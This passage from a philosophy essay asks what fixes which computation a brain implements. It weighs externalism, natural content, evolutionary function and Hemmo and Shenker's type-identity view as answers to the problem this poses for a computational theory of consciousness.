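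A theory based on history has an even stranger consequence in a case imagined by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of him. The copy's brain has no evolutionary history, so none of its circuits has a function of the kind that selection produces. If only such functions can determine which computation a brain performs, nothing determines it for the copy. Then either there is no fact about what the copy experiences, or it experiences nothing.

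An *externalist*, who thinks that what is in a mind depends partly on what is outside the head, has an answer. Many philosophers accept this view about thoughts. Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance, which looks exactly like water, fills the lakes. People there who say "water" are thinking about that substance, even if their brains are just like ours in every relevant way. The externalist extends this to experience. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) cites Fred Dretske and Michael Tye for representational accounts of qualitative states (states that feel a certain way). If how an experience feels is determined by what it represents, and what it represents depends on surroundings, then we should expect identical brains in different surroundings to sometimes have different experiences.

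The externalist can also explain why the people who exchange surroundings don't notice a change. To notice one, they would have to compare the colour they see now with the one they remember. But the content of the memory may also depend on their surroundings, so it could change along with the experience.

This makes externalism consistent, but it is harder to accept for pain than for thoughts about water. If externalism is true of pain, two patients with identical brains could receive the same anaesthetic, and one could be in agony while the other felt nothing, because of where they live or how their ancestors found food. An externalist can reply that pain represents bodily damage and that the two patients' surroundings are too similar to make a difference. That would make such cases rare, but the theory would still allow them.

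An externalist can accept that experiences such as pain do not depend on an observer's interpretation, because a creature's history is the same whether or not anyone knows about it.

### The interpreter regress

Fixing a computation by its content creates a problem for a theory of consciousness if that content depends on an observer's interpretation. Shagrir says that users partly determine what a laptop's states represent, but that presumably nobody outside a brain determines what its states represent. Percy argues that a theory of consciousness can't appeal to an interpreter, as we can with laptops, because the interpreter's point of view is the kind of thing the theory is supposed to explain.

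Suppose Anna's brain fits two groupings and Ben's interpretation determines which one fixes her experience. Ben can interpret her only if he has a mind, which on the functionalist's theory also depends on a privileged computation. If a third person chooses Ben's computation, a fourth must choose the third's, and so on without end. If Anna chooses Ben's, each of them needs the other to have a mind first. If Ben's mind needs no interpreter, something else fixed his computation, and it could presumably have fixed Anna's too. Percy adds that interpretation would give people too much power over one another, since an observer could change whether someone else was conscious just by interpreting them differently.

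Natural theories of content try to avoid this by explaining representation without interpreters. On causal theories, a state represents what reliably causes it. Other theories appeal to the state's role in the system, to a structural match between the system and what it represents, or to what evolution or learning selected the state to do. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea describes the aim as explaining what makes something a representation and what gives it its content. If such a theory succeeds, we could use it to specify what Anna's brain states represent without mentioning Ben. But some philosophers think that only conscious states have content in their own right, and a functionalist can't use that kind of content to explain consciousness without circularity.

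It isn't clear that any natural theory gives a single answer. Shagrir mentions a cow detector that sometimes responds to a horse in poor light. Suppose it is a three-band device in which cows produce high voltage and horses in poor light produce middle voltage. If middle voltage represents a cow, the detector is making a mistake, and we should group middle with high. If it represents something that isn't a cow, the detector is right, and we should group middle with low. The same animals cause the same voltages on both readings, so a theory based only on causal relations can't determine which reading is correct.

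Theories with more resources may do better, but Fresco and colleagues point out that semantic solutions rely on a theory of representation, and that the nature of representation is itself difficult and disputed.

Egan's *Content is pragmatic* argues that the theory in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* secures determinate content only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. This is harmless if content is a gloss, as Egan believes. But if content determines what a system experiences, and our explanatory interests are needed to determine content, then the system's experience again depends on its interpreters.

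### Many ways of dividing a state space

Hemmo and Shenker think that neither content nor surroundings can single out a computation unless mental kinds are physical kinds. They start from statistical mechanics, which relates the behaviour of large things to that of their particles. A gas's *microstate* is its exact physical state at a moment. A *macrovariable*, such as its volume, is one aspect of the microstate, and all the microstates that share that aspect form a *macrostate*.

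We can divide microstates into macrostates in infinitely many ways, even for a single particle in a box. We could call the left half of the box 0 and the right half 1, or cut the box into a thousand strips and label them 0 and 1 alternately. As the particle moves, the two divisions give different strings of digits. Hemmo and Shenker say that implementing a computation requires a "harmony" between how the microstate changes and how we divide the possible microstates, so one physical process can implement many computations.

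The divisions exist, but most of them don't give a computation with fixed rules, as we saw when one grouping of the warming rock's temperatures gave 0011. Hemmo and Shenker use the simple mapping account, which makes it easy to find divisions that work. For stricter accounts, they rely on particular examples, including Shagrir's. These examples show that some systems implement several computations, which is all Hemmo and Shenker say they need. But the examples don't show that a human brain implements several computations that would each go with a different experience.

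### Why the environment only moves the choice

A thermometer responds to a gas's temperature and a pressure gauge to its pressure, so each favours one macrovariable of the gas. Perhaps a computer's environment favours one of its computations in the same way.

Hemmo and Shenker reply that the environment has many macrovariables too. A laptop's screen affects its user's eyes, for example, while its heat warms the desk. Both are real physical interactions, and each involves a different aspect of the laptop. To say that the eyes matter and the desk doesn't, we have to favour one part of the environment, and nothing in the laptop or the environment determines which part to favour. Adding a further environment raises the same question. Even if we treat the laptop and its environment as one large system, we can divide its states in infinitely many ways as well.

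This is a good argument against the idea that interaction as such determines which computation a system performs. An externalist will reply that only certain interactions count, such as those that control behaviour. Hemmo and Shenker consider whether the places where nerves make muscles contract might determine which brain states matter. They object that those places also have many macrovariables, and that we call some of them "behaviour" because our senses respond to them. They think that simply declaring these the right ones leads to the behaviourism that Putnam described.

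The charge of behaviourism is not fully supported, because it relies on the free grouping of internal states that Chalmers's requirement of independent components was meant to prevent. Some systems may implement several computations, but it doesn't follow that every system with a given behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. A functionalist could therefore use behaviour to choose between two or three groupings without making behaviour the only thing that matters.

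The externalist still has to explain why behaviour or survival should fix the computation. Biologists have good reasons to be interested in survival, but it is less obvious why an experience should correspond to the grouping that helped someone's ancestors survive.

### Stopping at a physical kind

Hemmo and Shenker stop the regress with a *type-identity theory*, on which each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of physical state. On this view, a person's experience is identical to one of the many macrovariables of their brain. Nobody has to select that macrovariable, just as nobody has to select which molecules are water. People see a laptop as running a word processor because the macrovariable that is their experience is correlated with one macrovariable of the laptop and not with others.

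An identity can end a regress, because if two things are the same, there is no further fact that joins them. But the theory doesn't yet guarantee a single experience. Suppose seeing red is one macrovariable and seeing green is another. A brain's microstate has many macrovariables at once, so the theory also needs the claim that no brain has both of these together, each as part of a separate whole mind. This may well be true, but it is a claim about brains and doesn't follow from the identity theory.

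A functionalist might try to stop the regress in the same way, by saying that seeing red is identical to implementing a certain computation and that nothing has to select it. Hemmo and Shenker would object that this makes experience *multiply realizable*, meaning that physically different states can be the same kind of experience, and they think multiple realizability is incompatible with physicalism. Suppose a brain state and a silicon state are both pains but have no physical aspect in common. They argue that the two states can then both be pains only because they are on some list of the states that count. If the list is physical, the states have something physical in common after all. If it isn't, every pain involves a non-physical fact.

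A functionalist can reply that the two states do have something physical in common. They share a pattern of causes and effects, and someone who knew all the physical facts and laws could work out that both have it, without consulting a list. Hemmo and Shenker could answer that the pattern is therefore a physical kind and isn't genuinely multiply realized. But then "type identity" no longer excludes silicon minds, and the disagreement is mainly about what to call the pattern.

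Hemmo and Shenker don't present their theory as functionalist. They allow scientists to describe the relevant brain states as a computation when convenient, but say this description isn't what makes the states mental. Percy notes that they identify the mind with macrovariables that brain science has yet to discover, so their solution can't rescue a computational theory of consciousness. Hemmo and Shenker accept the argument's conclusion and explain experience in another way.

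### Comparing the proposals

A functionalist needs a proposal that yields one computation, doesn't presuppose the consciousness it is meant to explain, and lets different materials support the same experience.

| What fixes the computation | Does it yield one? | Is it circular about consciousness? | Does it keep multiple realizability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conscious interpreter | Only for each interpreter | Yes | Yes |
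| Natural content | Only if the content is determinate | No, if the theory explains content without consciousness | Yes, but surroundings or history may matter |
| Immediate surroundings | Not if inputs and outputs have rival groupings too | No | Yes |
| Evolutionary function | Sometimes | No | Yes, but not for copies without the right history |
| Type identity | Only if no brain has two rival experiences | No, but experience picks out the computation | No, according to Hemmo and Shenker |

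Natural content and evolutionary function are the most promising options for someone who wants to remain a functionalist, but both change the sufficiency claim. On either option, a machine could run the same program as a conscious brain, with the same causal structure at every grain, and lack the brain's experience because the machine's states had the wrong content or history. A functionalist who accepts this has to say that consciousness consists in implementing a computation in the right setting.

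Treating an abstract causal pattern as the physical kind would avoid that change, since the pattern is entirely inside the system. But the more abstract the pattern, the more easily one system can have two such patterns at once. A functionalist has to rule out that brains have both by studying them, or accept that a brain with both patterns would have two minds.
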